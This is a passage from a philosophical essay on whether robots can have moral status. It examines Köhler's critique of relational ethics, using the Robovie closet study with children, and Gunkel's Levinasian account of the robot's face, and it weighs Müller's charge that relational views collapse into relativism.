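The twin's insides are nothing like a brain, and someone might suggest that this is the problem. The Global Brain, which also goes back to Block, removes that difference. Every adult on Earth acts as a single neuron, with a phone and a list of numbers to call when other people call them. (Köhler concedes that there are far too few of us for this.) Together the calls reproduce the workings of a human brain and control a robot body that acts much as a human would.

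Functionalists define a mental state by its role in relation to inputs, outputs and other mental states, so they must say that the Global Brain has a mind like ours. But to many people it seems to have no mind at all, in which case it also seems clear that we should shut it down to save one human life.

A functionalist will reply that the system looks mindless only because it is so spread out. A tiny intelligent creature travelling through your brain would see scattered cells and might not suspect that anyone was there. Köhler doesn't need to decide who is right. If the functionalist persuades you, shutting down the Global Brain to save a person will start to look like a real dilemma. The robot's behaviour and your relation to it will be the same as before, and only your view of whether it has a mind will have changed.

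He makes the same point in the other direction with Data, the android in *Star Trek*. On some theories, a being has mental states only if it has the right kind of evolutionary history, which a manufactured android lacks. Even if Data remained just as courteous and clever, anyone who came to accept such a theory would probably stop thinking that he has the same moral status as a human.

### What the children thought of Robovie

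Köhler's remaining case is a real robot. In *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now*, Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012) studied 90 children, 30 each aged 9, 12 and 15, with equal numbers of boys and girls. According to WNYC Studios' *I, Robovie*, the sessions took place in Seattle in 2007, and the idea came from a closet scene in a science-fiction film that the psychologists had watched together.

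Each child spent about 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot on wheels. It shook hands, talked about coral at an aquarium, asked for help with a ball blocking its way, and complimented the child's shoes but wrongly called them orange. It also asked for a hug, and 94 per cent of the children gave it one. The researchers controlled it remotely throughout, partly because they wanted behaviour that no robot could yet produce on its own.

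During a guessing game, a second experimenter came in and told Robovie that nobody needed it any more and that it had to go into the closet. Robovie protested that this was unfair because it had not finished its turn. When she said that it was just a robot and that this didn't matter to it, Robovie answered that it did matter and that she had hurt its feelings. She led it away by the arm while it said it was scared of being alone in the dark.

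A 50-minute interview followed. Some of the answers were as follows.

| Percentage of children who said that | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie has feelings | 67 | 70 | 43 | 60 |
| Robovie can be their friend | 83 | 87 | 60 | 77 |
| it was not all right to put Robovie in the closet | 57 | 70 | 37 | 54 |
| Robovie was right that stopping its turn was unfair | 90 | 100 | 73 | 88 |
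| a person cannot own Robovie | 13 | 20 | 10 | 14 |

For comparison, 98 per cent said that it would be wrong to put a person in the closet in a similar situation, and every child was happy to put a broom there. Kahn and colleagues also applied a stricter test. To pass, a child had to say that it was wrong to put Robovie in the closet, that it would still be wrong in a country where people do this all the time, and that the reason concerned fairness or Robovie's well-being. On this test, 31 per cent judged that Robovie had suffered a moral wrong, compared with 74 per cent for a person.

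The children do not seem to have been pretending. Rachel Severson, a member of the team, had separately asked children aged 7 and 10 whether they had to pretend that Pleo, the robotic dinosaur, could feel their touch. Her question revealed that children were pretending about a stuffed dog, but children who thought Pleo had social and moral qualities were not.

The study is good evidence that a robot can arouse sincere moral regard, at least for an hour in a laboratory. It is much weaker evidence for the next claim in Köhler's argument, that we will judge Robovie unworthy of moral consideration once someone shows us the remote control and explains that the robot is a puppet. He may well be right, but Kahn and colleagues did not test this. They interviewed the children before telling them about the control, and 81 per cent rejected the suggestion that someone at a computer was controlling Robovie.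 To test the claim, researchers could tell half the children about the operator before the interview and compare their answers with the other half's.

The answers bear on whether judgements about minds and morals go together. Kahn and colleagues sorted the children into four groups by their pattern of answers. One group of 29 scored high on questions about Robovie's mind, social life and moral standing, and another of 25 scored moderate to low on all three. A third group, of 28, credited Robovie with a rich mental and social life but only moderate moral standing. This third group is consistent with Köhler's claim that people withhold moral status where they see no mind, because the claim doesn't imply that they grant it wherever they see one.

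The remaining 8 children fit his view less well. They gave Robovie high moral standing, averaging 10.3 out of 14, but averaged only 1.6 out of 4 on the questions about its mind. The 25 sceptical children averaged 1.0 on the same mental questions and only 2.3 on the moral ones. So a small difference in how much mind the children saw in Robovie went with a very large difference in how much they thought it mattered. But the group of 8 still attributed some mind to Robovie, and it is a very small sample.

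Gunkel and Coeckelbergh would not find the overall match surprising either. If people first bond with a robot and then project a mind onto it, the children who cared most about Robovie should also have attributed the richest mind to it. A survey taken at one moment can't show whether the bond or the attribution came first.

### When mind-reading misfires

Köhler's argument against the relational approach, written out in steps, is this:

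1. Our judgements about whether Blockhead twins, the Global Brain and Robovie have moral status follow our judgements about whether they have minds.
2. A plausible account of moral status should explain why.
3. If moral regard were enough by itself, Robovie would have moral status for as long as it fooled us and lose it when we found out. This is implausible.
4. The relational ethicist should therefore count only responses formed in suitable conditions. Much of our moral regard comes from the ability to read other minds, so one condition should be that this ability has not misfired.
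5. Nobody can say when it has misfired without saying which things have minds and how we can tell.
6. So the relational approach depends on a theory of mind, which it had promised to do without.

A relational ethicist could explain the Robovie case differently. When the children learn about the operator, they learn that they had been talking to a hidden person. Perhaps they give up their regard for the robot because they never had the relation with it that they thought they had, and not because it turns out to have no mind. This is a reasonable explanation of Robovie, but it does not cover a Blockhead twin, which has no hidden operator. Nor does it easily explain Sophia, a humanoid robot that Köhler also discusses. Sophia has a name and people respond to it warmly, but he thinks our inclination to give it moral status disappears when we learn that it is little more than a "chat-bot with a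 face".

When people know that a robot is a puppet or a machine, they seem to withdraw the *judgement* that it counts morally, but some of the *feeling* stays. Köhler himself says that people's emotional reaction to the closet scene can linger when they know that Robovie is a puppet. Paro's users stroke it gently while knowing that it is a machine. Kahn and colleagues quote an owner of AIBO, a robot dog, who had been fascinated by the technology and still called the dog "more of a person to me". If the feeling confers moral status, Robovie keeps its status after everyone has seen the remote control, which very few people will accept. If the considered judgement confers it, Köhler can point out that the judgement follows what people believe about the robot's mind.

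An obvious objection is that this begs the question, because Köhler chose cases in which minds matter, while a relational ethicist thinks that forests and rivers can have moral status without them. Köhler replies, first, that his challenge is only to explain why the judgements go together in *these* cases, and it would stand even if some mindless things had moral status. Second, the condition he proposes applies only to moral regard that comes from mind-reading. If people feel a special kind of regard for a magnificent oak, and it doesn't come from mind-reading, then mind-reading can't have misfired in producing it, and the oak keeps whatever status that regard gives it. Robots are different because the regard they arouse very plausibly does come from mind-reading.

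I think these answers meet the charge of circularity, but they also show how limited the conclusion is. A theory of colour needs an account of normal daylight, and this doesn't stop colour from being response-dependent. A relational ethicist could likewise accept the condition about mind-reading and still hold that responses create moral status. But she would have to give up the claim that her view avoids the problem of other minds. She would also reach much the same verdicts about robots as someone who says outright that there is no moral status without a mind.

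A bolder option is to reject the judgements in step 1. Coeckelbergh has questioned what he sees as a Western, and especially Cartesian, obsession with separating humans from machines, and he might say that our certainty about Blockhead comes from it. Köhler allows for this kind of reply in a note, but says it needs a reason beyond the intuitions being inconvenient. Pointing to their cultural origin is not enough, because the woman's tenderness towards her Paro has a cultural origin too.

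### The reply: properties come afterwards

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh do not discuss Köhler, but they answer Sætra, Nyholm and Safdari together. They say all three wrongly assume that a relational approach has to eliminate properties, when it keeps them and gives them a different role.

They credit Joshua Gellers, who works on rights for robots and for nature, with noticing this. In *Rights for Robots* (2020), Gellers points out that Coeckelbergh's 2010 version had allowed for properties as they appear to us. Gellers thinks properties should have a larger role, and combines them with relations in his own theory.

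Gunkel and Coeckelbergh turn Sætra's accusation back on the properties approach. They argue that we respond first and posit the properties that justify the response "retroactively", a term they borrow from the philosopher Slavoj Žižek. If so, the properties approach treats an effect as a cause and is itself "a camouflaged variety of relationalism".

This has some force against Sætra's causal claim. He says that properties produce relations, and they reply that relations produce the properties we think we see. Both can be true, since Paro's fur helps to start the relation, which may then lead the woman to say that Paro is happy. But the fur was there before she said anything, so the reply covers only the inner properties that people ascribe to a robot, not everything that draws them to it.

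Gellers's point helps less than it seems to, because apparent properties are what Sætra called perceived properties, and Köhler argues against views that rely on them. Robovie appeared to be scared of the dark, but the children might reconsider whether this appearance should count when they learn how it came about.

### Does explaining an ascription justify it?

Even if we cite a being's properties only after we have responded to it, those properties may still determine whether we responded well. Similarly, fingerprints can be good evidence against a suspect even if the detective first suspected him on a hunch.

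Gunkel and Coeckelbergh's reply doesn't answer Nyholm's objection, because he agreed at the outset that we don't reason from properties first. They give a fuller account of how we come to treat others as we do, but he could accept all of it and still ask which treatment is appropriate.

They might say that I have missed the more radical part, that we project the properties afterwards rather than find them. An account of where a belief came from discredits it when we would have formed the belief whether or not it was true. Most of the children who met Robovie, for example, said that it had feelings, and they said so because of lines that the researchers had planned for it. They would probably have said the same if a robot with real feelings had spoken those lines, so what they said is poor evidence either way. But then projection is a reason to *distrust* our regard for robots. The better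 the retroactive account fits an encounter, the less we can learn from that encounter about how we ought to treat the robot.

*Dangerous liaisons* (2025) raises a similar worry about social AI, which companies design to evoke moral responses. If we often relate morally to others in mistaken ways, we need further normative grounds for distinguishing relations in which we ascribe moral status properly from those in which we don't. An account of how the responses arise won't supply these grounds, since it applies equally to proper and improper ascriptions.

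Gunkel and Coeckelbergh also describe their reversal as deriving the *is* from a prior *ought*. This is often right as psychology. A mill owner who has decided that he owes his workers nothing may well come to believe that cotton dust is harmless. But the dust will damage their lungs whatever he decides. If the reversal is only about what people come to believe, it leaves open how he ought to treat his workers. If it is about what is true of the workers, it is false in this case.

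The best defence is to deny that moral status needs any justification beyond the practice of ascribing it. If moral status is like money, then explaining how people came to accept something does explain why it has that status. But even money has to meet conditions. A shopkeeper who discovers that a banknote she accepted last week is forged concludes that it was never money, because it didn't come from the bank. A relational ethicist could reply that this partly supports her view, since coming from the bank is a relation and not an inner property of the paper. She would then have to say which relation Robovie lacked, and why its absence matters more than the hug.

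One part of the reply is not about ascription. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh write that before we know what another being is, we are already "obligated" to respond to it. If that is true, at least one duty does not depend on first identifying properties. But an obligation to respond to Robovie in some way doesn't settle whether it is wrong to shut it in a closet. The woman in the nursing home also encounters the walking frame before anyone has examined what it is. If she has this duty to Paro and not to the frame, something must explain the difference. Gunkel's case for the duty comes from Levinas, who found it in the face of another human being.

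## Can Levinas's ethics of the other apply to machines?

Levinas was asking how anything could interrupt a person's ordinary concern with herself, not which beings have moral status. He thought that another person interrupts it simply by confronting her. Gunkel argues that a robot might do this too.

### What Levinas means by the face

A person can eat, use, own or understand most of what she meets in a day. For Levinas, these are all ways of making the world her own. Bread becomes part of her body, a house becomes her home, and a stone she recognises as limestone becomes one more case of something she already knows. Levinas calls this reducing the other to "the same".

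Another person resists being reduced to my idea of them. I may think of my neighbour as a grumpy man who dislikes dogs, but he can always say something that doesn't fit. In *Totality and Infinity* (1961), Levinas calls this way of presenting oneself, "exceeding the idea of the other in me", the "face". He says that the face is not a set of qualities that form an image, and that it overflows every image it leaves behind. So he does not mean my neighbour's facial features, although my neighbour does confront me through a visible body.

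Levinas explains the face mainly through speech. When I talk to my neighbour, even about himself, he remains outside what I say and can object to it. He also answers for his own words, and can explain them or take them back. None of this lets me see into his mind, and Levinas grants that a speaker keeps the freedom to lie. But I can only wonder whether my neighbour is lying if I have already taken him to be addressing me. This is why Coeckelbergh and Gunkel think that doubt about other minds does not undermine Levinas's ethics, which starts from the fact that the other person is beyond my grasp.

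His other main example is murder. A cliff resists a climber because it is hard. A person may be almost powerless to stop me from killing him, yet he confronts me with the command not to. Levinas calls this ethical resistance. He knows that murder is common, but breaking the command doesn't show that it didn't apply to the murderer.

### Why responsibility comes before knowledge and choice

"First philosophy" is an old name for the part of philosophy on which the rest depends. Western philosophers have usually given that place to metaphysics, the study of what there is. Levinas gave it to ethics, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emmanuel Levinas* lists a work of 1984 called "Ethics as First Philosophy". He had already made the case in his book of 1961. Reconstructed in steps, it is roughly this:

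1. Knowledge requires criticism, so a knower has to be able to question her own way of taking things.
2. She cannot do this alone, because any standard she sets for herself is another exercise of the freedom she is supposed to be questioning.
3. Another person calls that freedom into question by facing her, and this is what Levinas means by ethics.
4. So knowledge of what there is depends on ethics.

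Step 2 is the easiest to doubt. If I walk into a table in the dark, I learn that I was wrong about where it was, without anyone having to face me. Levinas could answer that the collision corrects my belief but doesn't require me to justify myself. That difference is real, but it makes the argument more convincing about moral criticism than about knowledge in general. He also writes that the face is not a piece of reasoning but something that shows itself, so he relies largely on readers recognising the experience he describes, more than on argument.

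Responsibility comes before choice in a more straightforward sense. Suppose a starving man asks me for bread. I can give him some, refuse, pretend I have none or cross the street. On Levinas's view, whichever I do, I am responding to his claim on me. Unlike a promise, that claim binds me without my agreement. Levinas says the will can take up the responsibility in whatever sense it likes, but "is not free to refuse this responsibility itself".

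Levinas also sees the relation as lopsided. In an interview on My Jewish Learning's *Responsibility in the Face of the Other*, he agrees that I owe more to the other than to myself, and calls ethics "against nature" because it forbids me to put my own existence first. He also denies that this difference between me and the other comes from different "properties" in each of us, which is a useful claim for relational ethicists.

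### From human beings to animals and things

Levinas was thinking of human beings. In his 1961 book, he wrote that neither hunting nor the extermination of living beings aims at the face. He was less strict in a 1986 interview with graduate students from the University of Warwick. He allowed that one cannot entirely refuse a dog a face, but insisted that the human face comes first, and he said he didn't know whether a snake has one.

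Several later writers took this hesitation further than Levinas did. Jacques Derrida complained that Levinas, like Descartes, saw animals as machines without access to meaning, and wrote about what happens when an animal looks back at us. Schroeder, in *What Is the Trace of the Original Face?*, calls Levinas's view "fundamentally anthropocentric" (centred on humans) and looks to Zen Buddhism for a face-to-face encounter with animals. Matthew Calarco argued that if we do not know where the face begins and ends, we have to allow that anything might take on a face. Silvia Benso went beyond living things in *The Face of Things* (2000). Stauffer, in *An Interview with Silvia Benso*, asks what we might owe to things, and lists kitchen spoons among the topics of their conversation.

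In "Facing Animals", Coeckelbergh and Gunkel follow Derrida and Calarco and find nothing in Levinas's account of the ethical relation that would exclude animals in advance. So they ask under what conditions a particular animal can "take on" a face, rather than whether animals can suffer. Their answers are mostly about human practices. Farming families often forbid their children to name the animals intended for slaughter, because it is very hard to eat a piglet that has a name. English speakers call the animal a pig and its meat pork. A dog that lives in the house is one of the family, while the layout of an industrial slaughterhouse makes it almost impossible for a worker to have a personal relation with any of the animals.

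These are good observations about how people come to care about animals, or fail to, but they are less clearly about the face in Levinas's sense. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel call naming one of the mechanisms by which a thing "acquires a face", and they note that the Nazis replaced prisoners' names with numbers. If a name gives someone a face, then taking the name away should remove it. But Levinas's standard examples are the stranger, the widow and the orphan, and a stranger has a claim on me even if I don't know his name. The numbering was so terrible because the prisoner still had exactly the same claim on the guard as before.

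Coeckelbergh and Gunkel could reply that naming only helps people notice a face. Then the face was there before anyone noticed it, which is much closer to Levinas but also makes the face look like something the animal has. They want to avoid this, and warn that "having a face" must not become one more property to check for. Yet just before this warning, they say that the question to ask in practice is whether this particular animal has a face. Calarco's argument has the same difficulty, because if we don't know where the face begins and ends, there is apparently something about the snake that we don't know.

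### Gunkel's applied Levinas

Gunkel extends Levinas's ethics to robots in *Robot Rights*, under the name "applied Levinasian philosophy". The most thorough examination of this step is Tachibana's Japanese conference paper on the difficulties of relation-based moral status, *関係に基づいた非-人間的なものへの道徳的地位の付与とその難点* (2023). On Tachibana's reading, Gunkel takes two ideas from Levinas. The first, that the ethical relation comes before questions of being, is meant to replace the properties approach. The second, a criticism of reducing the other to the same, is meant to rule out anthropomorphism.

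Kate Darling, who studies how people treat robots, proposed legal protection for social robots because people can't help anthropomorphising them and feel that abusing them is wrong, even when they know the machines feel nothing. Gunkel objected that feelings are too capricious to settle moral standing, and that Darling protects robots only for the sake of humans. He also thought that seeing a robot as a sort of person makes it a mirror of oneself, which is what Levinas opposed. Leonardo's *Review of Robot Rights* describes Gunkel's aim as breaking the chain of association from resembling a human to being a person and having rights.

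Tachibana agrees with Gunkel that people who widen the moral circle step by step, from humans to animals and then perhaps to robots, usually do it by finding what the newcomers have in common with us, which leaves out how they differ. Tachibana also allows that Gunkel may only want to borrow a few of Levinas's ideas, not interpret him correctly. But those ideas can depend on other parts of Levinas's philosophy, so it matters whether they still work on their own.

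### A face is not an appearance

The designers of the social robot Paro gave it large eyes so that people would respond to them. In *Countenance—Mask—Avatar*, Dieter Mersch asks what it means to look into the face of a robot or an avatar. He says that the face is an opening to the other, not an image that someone can animate at will or a screen for simulation. This is faithful to Levinas, for whom the face exceeds every image of it. We can infer that a machine's lifelike look is no evidence that it has a face in this sense.

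Gunkel can accept that looking like a seal pup does not show that Paro has a face, as he had already criticised Darling for relying on how robots appear. He can add that, by the same reasoning, looking like a filing cabinet would not show that it lacks one.

This keeps the possibility open, but it weakens Gunkel's case considerably. The relational approach to robots is plausible largely because people sometimes respond to machines as they would to someone, as when the woman strokes her Paro or the children hug Robovie. If appearances don't count, we can't tell from these cases that a face was present. Wohl, of Lancaster University, explored whether Levinas's face could help to explain how non-experts deal with robots, and suggested an ethics based on the user *seeing* the robot as infinitely complex. This may be right as psychology. But Levinas's infinite is what exceeds my idea of the other,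 and a user's belief that a machine is endlessly complex is one of her ideas about it.

### Hunger, mortality and speech

Tachibana's first main objection is that Levinas does, after all, set conditions on what can count as the other. One is language, because for Levinas the other calls to me and I answer. Tachibana does not think this rules robots out, because we could understand language broadly, as whatever lets us treat something as a partner in communication. Robots already produce sentences without anyone having to suppose they are conscious.

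But Levinas did not think that everything that emits a signal confronts me as an other. The person to whom I am responsible has a body that needs food and can be injured, and Levinas says that recognising the other *is* recognising a hunger. If so, even a generous extension of his ethics requires a moral patient to have a particular property, namely a vulnerable body with needs. Animals can meet this condition, so "Facing Animals" withstands the objection fairly well.

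Robots are harder to include than animals. Animals get hungry naturally, but a robot could be hungry in the relevant sense only if someone built it that way. Its engineers would be creating a being that could suffer. Tachibana points out that on some views about the asymmetry between pain and pleasure, making such a robot would harm it. Gunkel had raised a similar worry against the properties approach, that it might be unethical to build a machine that feels pain in order to give it rights. If Levinas's other has to be hungry, the worry applies to Gunkel's own approach too.

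In a footnote, Tachibana suggests a way around this, though he admits it is not fully worked out. What matters about the hungry person may be that he could die but has not yet died, rather than that hunger hurts, which would let us separate vulnerability from pain. Tachibana asks whether a robot that could feel pain but could never be destroyed would have moral status because of its pain. I suspect most people would say yes, in which case mortality can't be all that matters. The suggestion also would not obviously strengthen the case for today's machines. When Paro's battery runs down at night, someone charges it, and in the morning it is just as it was. If its makers could copy everything that distinguishes one Paro from another into a new body, it is hard to say what would count as killing it.

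The best relational reply is that something can matter morally without being able to go hungry. On Levinas's account, I encounter a starving man's need as an appeal, and I am responsible for him before I have classified him as anything. This is right about the order of events, and it fits Levinas's remark that the difference between me and the other doesn't depend on properties.

Even if we should respond to an appeal before knowing who or what is making it, it doesn't follow that an appeal can exist without someone in need. Suppose a man hears a baby crying in an empty flat, breaks the door down and finds a loudspeaker playing a recording. He was right to break in, and it would have been wrong to wait for evidence about the baby's nervous system. But no one had appealed to him. He owes the loudspeaker no care and can switch it off. The example supports Levinas's view that we should respond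 first, but what the man owes after that depends on what he finds.

### Who does the deciding?

In a passage from *Robot Rights* quoted in the LSE review, Gunkel's key question is how another being comes to appear before me "and how I decide" to respond to it. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh similarly wrote in 2025 that moral status depends partly on "how we decide to respond".

This sounds unlike Levinas, for whom the other's claim on me comes before any decision of mine. The objection is an inference from comparing the two texts, and neither Tachibana nor the LSE reviewer makes it in this form. The reviewer comes close when he complains that Gunkel's approach still needs a human subject to experience the other. "Facing Animals" also warns against a "decisionist" reading of its advice, since people have limited power to change their relations with animals, and a privileged few might otherwise impose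 their decisions on everyone else.

Gunkel has a fair answer, since Levinas also leaves me free to choose how I respond. I can feed a starving man or find him a doctor, but I can't choose whether he has a claim on me. Likewise, the obligation that Gunkel and Coeckelbergh describe comes first, and I decide only how to respond to it.

But their sentence is about moral *status*, and they also say that people confer it. If I walk past the starving man, Levinas would say that the man's claim on me is as strong as ever and that I have failed him. If the man's status depended on how I decided to respond, my walking past would help to settle what he was owed, which is close to the opposite of what Levinas thought. Gunkel could separate the claim from the status by saying that the claim is unconditional and that societies confer status later. Levinas would then support Gunkel's view about how we should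 respond to others, but not the view that relations or decisions determine who counts.

### Reading Levinas against himself

Gunkel generally replies to worries about faithfulness by saying that he isn't trying to be faithful to Levinas. He openly keeps Levinas's account of the ethical relation while rejecting its restriction to humans. When Coeckelbergh and Gunkel answered the philosopher Michal Piekarski's criticism of "Facing Animals", they described their position as "mainly inspired by" Heidegger, Levinas and Derrida. Philosophers are entitled to adapt Levinas in this way, and if he was wrong about snakes, they can reject that part of his view.

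They also argue that anyone who says in advance that only humans, or only living bodies, can have a face has already decided who can make an ethical claim. This puts knowledge before ethics again, and lets people decide what may call their own decisions into question. On this view, Levinas made the mistake he criticised in others when he gave the human face priority.

I find this persuasive as a warning against dogmatism. Someone who has decided that fish can't suffer may well stop noticing what a fish does on the deck of a boat. It is a much weaker reason to think that machines can have faces, because being open to such an encounter doesn't show that one has happened. Levinas describes someone who speaks, goes hungry and can die, and Derrida could point to an animal that looks back at him. To extend the argument to robots, Gunkel needs a comparable description of being confronted by a machine,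 and it can't rely on the robot's appearance or on our habit of treating things as people.

He also has to explain what "face" still means if any condition for having one counts as a dogma. Without such conditions, the walking frame beside the woman's bed could have a face too. Benso might welcome that conclusion, but it would not help the woman decide whether she may switch Paro off.

### The third party

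So far I have considered only two parties, me and the other. Levinas knew that this was not enough, because my infinite responsibility for the person in front of me leaves open what happens to everybody else.

Levinas's answer is "the third party". In *Totality and Infinity* (1961), the third party is already present in the face and "looks at me in the eyes of the Other". Levinas wanted to distinguish the ethical relation from an intimacy in which two people forget the rest of the world. Whatever passes between me and the other concerns everyone. In *Otherwise than Being* (1974), the third party is another neighbour, who is also my neighbour's neighbour. I don't know what these two have done to each other, or which of them comes first. I am responsible to both, so I have to compare people whom Levinas had called incomparable. He calls this justice, and uses it to introduce weighing, calculation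 and politics.

Tachibana thinks that Gunkel has no equivalent of this and needs one. He imagines a person, H, who becomes attached to a pet robot, R, and starts to treat it with moral consideration. This can happen between the two of them, but if R is to have a *right*, other people must recognise it as well, and H has responsibilities to those people too. If R and one of them come into conflict, may H restrict one to protect the other, or even sacrifice a person for R? Tachibana argues that Gunkel's "thinking otherwise" works only as long as he ignores such questions. A closed relation between H and R might not even respect the robot as other, since H could be absorbing it into her own life.

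Gunkel might say that his question comes before any ranking of claims, and that ranking them is a job for law and politics. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel say that being unable to settle who counts may be a practical problem for society, but is perhaps less of a problem for moral theory. This is an odd defence for a book called *Robot Rights*, because a right is a claim that holds even against people who have never met the robot.

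Levinas's idea of the third party would give Gunkel little help in weighing a robot's claims against those of humans. Suppose that a woman in a care home has a robot seal, Paro, which squeaks at night and keeps the resident in the next bed awake. Levinas can explain why the carer may not think only about the woman and her seal, but he says much less about how to compare all three. If the carer goes by need, the resident needs sleep and the woman perhaps needs comfort, but whether Paro needs anything depends on what it is like inside. If she goes by closeness, a much-loved Paro might come before a resident whom nobody visits, which would put a favourite ahead of Levinas's stranger. She could also put humans first, but Gunkel has given up the assumption that would allow her to.

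Levinas relies heavily on the assumption that the other and the third party are fellow human beings. As Tachibana notes, he could take this for granted, whereas Gunkel deliberately leaves open what the robot is. Even with the assumption, scholars disagree about whether Levinas gets from an unequal responsibility to one person to equal justice among many. Gunkel faces the same problem without that assumption, which makes it harder to solve.

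The one remaining reply appeals to kinship. Levinas thought of humanity as a family, but did not think resemblance was what made people brothers. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh have drawn on indigenous thinkers who speak of kinship with machines. Perhaps a robot could join the family without resembling anyone in it. The carer would then have to include Paro in the comparison, but she would still have to make it, just as a parent with one loaf and two children has to find out which child is hungrier in order to give that child more.

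## Can a relational judgement of moral status be mistaken?

A parent who gives a loaf to the less hungry of two children makes a mistake, because the other child needed it more. It is harder to say what would count as a mistake about the moral status of Paro, the robot seal. If moral status comes from how people relate to a being, and a woman treats her Paro as someone while her carer treats it as a machine, perhaps each is right from their own perspective and neither can correct the other.

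In *Artificial Consciousness and Artificial Ethics*, Torrance (2013) imagines a household with a robot gardener. Whenever it weeds badly, the owner treats it in ways that make it show convincing signs of distress. Torrance, a realist, thinks there is a correct answer to whether the robot is really in distress and whether the owner is wronging it, even if nobody can find it out. A whole society could therefore be wrong, either by worrying about machines that suffer only as a lawnmower "suffers" from the wrong fuel, or by ignoring machines that really do suffer. The people he calls social-relationists deny that there is a correct answer beyond the attitudes a society comes to adopt. They may take the question as seriously as he does, but they have no neutral way to judge between a society that protects its robot gardeners and one that doesn't.

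### Müller's pencils

Müller (2021), in *Is it time for robot rights?*, tries to state the relational argument plainly enough to test it. He calls the result a "nasty" reconstruction:

1. If I feel responsibility towards a thing, then it has moral status.
2. I feel responsibility towards robots.
3. So robots have moral status.

The argument is valid, and Müller accepts that premise 2 is often true. People grow attached to violins, cars and houses, and they see agents almost everywhere. He mentions a 1944 experiment in which Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of two triangles and a circle moving about. Nearly all the viewers described the movements as the actions of living beings, mostly persons.

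But Müller also likes nice pencils, and he expects himself and others to treat them with care. If he replaces "robots" with "pencils", premise 2 is still true and the argument is still valid, so pencils have moral status. He calls this "pretty close to absurd" and blames premise 1, which gives moral status to anything he happens to care about. He thinks it would be wrong to step on his pencil, but only because he matters. The pencil has what he calls derived moral status, the consideration that people owe to an object because it matters to someone who has moral status.

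Relational ethicists can fairly object that premise 1 is not quite what any of them wrote. Müller bases it partly on a sentence in which Gunkel says that social and moral status does not "necessarily" depend on what the other is, but on how we decide to respond. Müller says he will ignore the words "social" and "necessarily". But "necessarily" leaves room for other sources of moral status, and if Gunkel was thinking mainly of social status, the example of a man who is fond of stationery is irrelevant. The premise fits Coeckelbergh's view even less well, since he wrote in 2013 that nobody can simply decide who counts.

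Müller then extends the example from one person to a society of pencil-worshippers. Its members can ask visitors to respect their pencils and customs, but they can't require visitors to conclude that pencils have moral status. Likewise, if some society held that women with red hair had no moral status, he would not expect you to agree.

Müller then considers a stricter condition, that a thing has moral status only if I feel responsibility towards it and, on reflection, *want* to feel it. This would exclude passing whims, but he thinks the same consequences follow. He doesn't explain why, but a pencil-worshipper may have reflected for years and be glad of her devotion. People have also defended slavery in long and careful books, so reflection alone offers little protection to those whom a society excludes.

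### If belief can confer status, can it remove it?

The case of the red-haired women reverses the pencil argument, because it takes moral status away from someone who seems to have it rather than giving it to a thing that seems to lack it. Müller connects the two while discussing Danaher, although the connection fits Danaher's view badly, since Danaher was writing about what a robot's behaviour entitles us to believe. Müller starts with the conditional that if people believe robots have moral status, then robots have it, and strengthens it to the biconditional that robots have moral status if *and only if* people believe they do. He finds it hard to see how anyone could accept the conditional and reject the biconditional, because belief could then give robots moral status but not take it away.

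One can consistently hold that recognition is enough for moral status without holding that it is necessary. Marrying a citizen may be enough to give someone the right to live in a country, but people born there don't lose that right by staying single. A relational ethicist could similarly say that recognition is one source of moral status and that red-haired women have another, which their neighbours' contempt can't take away.

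She would then have to name the other source. If it is the women's ability to suffer and care about their own lives, she has accepted the properties approach for human beings and kept the relational approach for things like robots. If it is another relation, such as having a place in a community, the society may already have broken it. And Müller seems to be right about anything whose moral status comes only from people's belief, because it would have no moral status once they stopped believing.

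### What relativism would cost

Müller concludes that the relational turn is "a relativist account of moral status", meaning that claims about who counts are true or false only for a person or a society. Suppose nearly everyone in one country believes that red-haired women don't count. People there take these women's belongings and beat them when they complain, and nobody thinks anyone has been wronged. On a relativist account, the inhabitants are not mistaken, because there is no fact about who counts beyond what their society believes. A survey of those beliefs would therefore establish whether these women have moral status there. A neighbouring country that protects its red-haired women would not have a better view, and the inhabitants would not make moral progress if they began protecting these women too.

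Outsiders would also have no basis for criticism. They could say that the women have moral status in the outsiders' own country, but the inhabitants needn't dispute that. Müller points out that relativism weakens the case for taking robots seriously too, because a relativist has no answer to someone who says that robots have no moral status "for me/us".

He would like relational ethicists to say which of the usual positions on these questions they hold, for example whether they think "this robot is a moral patient" can be true or false. If that sentence only expresses an attitude, "red-haired women are moral patients" presumably does too.

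### Pluralism and perspectivism

Coeckelbergh wrote in his 2013 article that some ascriptions of moral status are better than others, but that judging them takes a "broader hermeneutics" (a wider practice of interpretation) than science and philosophical principles alone can provide. He wanted to allow for many moral subjects and "a plurality of truths", whereas the properties approach recognises only the person whom reason has convinced. He also hoped that knowing how people constructed women, slaves and animals in the past would make us more critical of how we construct things today. That seems right, but a history of changing attitudes can't show which changes were for the better. The inhabitants of the imagined country could read the same history and regret that their ancestors once treated red-haired women less harshly.

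In reply to Müller and other critics, Gunkel and Coeckelbergh argue that "relative" means "anything goes" only on a narrow understanding that belongs to a particular culture, and they offer several alternatives.

They take one from Robert Scott, who wrote about rhetoric in the 1960s. Scott denied that relativism means a society without standards. In his view, it describes circumstances in which people have to establish standards "cooperatively" and keep renewing them. A town might well settle its rules about noise this way. But in the imagined country, everyone except the red-haired women may have cooperated very well. A follower of Scott will want to say that this wasn't real cooperation because it left the women out. If so, at least one standard, that those affected must have a part in setting the rules, holds in that country although its inhabitants never agreed to it. The standard also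 assumes that the women's agreement matters, which the inhabitants deny. Babies and pigs would be worse off still, because they can't help set standards in any country.

Charles Ess, who works on digital ethics, proposes an "ethical pluralism" between absolutism and relativism. A pluralist accepts shared norms and expects people to interpret and apply them differently in different places. A community that buries its dead and one that burns them may both be following a norm of respect for the dead. Pluralism can therefore explain much moral variety without implying that every practice is acceptable.

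The case of the red-haired women depends on whether "they count" is a shared norm or one interpretation of a norm. If it is an interpretation, the inhabitants can say that they respect persons as much as anyone does, and that they interpret "person" in the local way. If it is a shared norm, "shared" can't mean that everyone accepts it, because the inhabitants don't, so the norm would have to bind them anyway. Ess's pluralism can then support criticism of the country, but only because it contains norms that don't depend on local acceptance, and Gunkel and Coeckelbergh do not explain where those norms come from.

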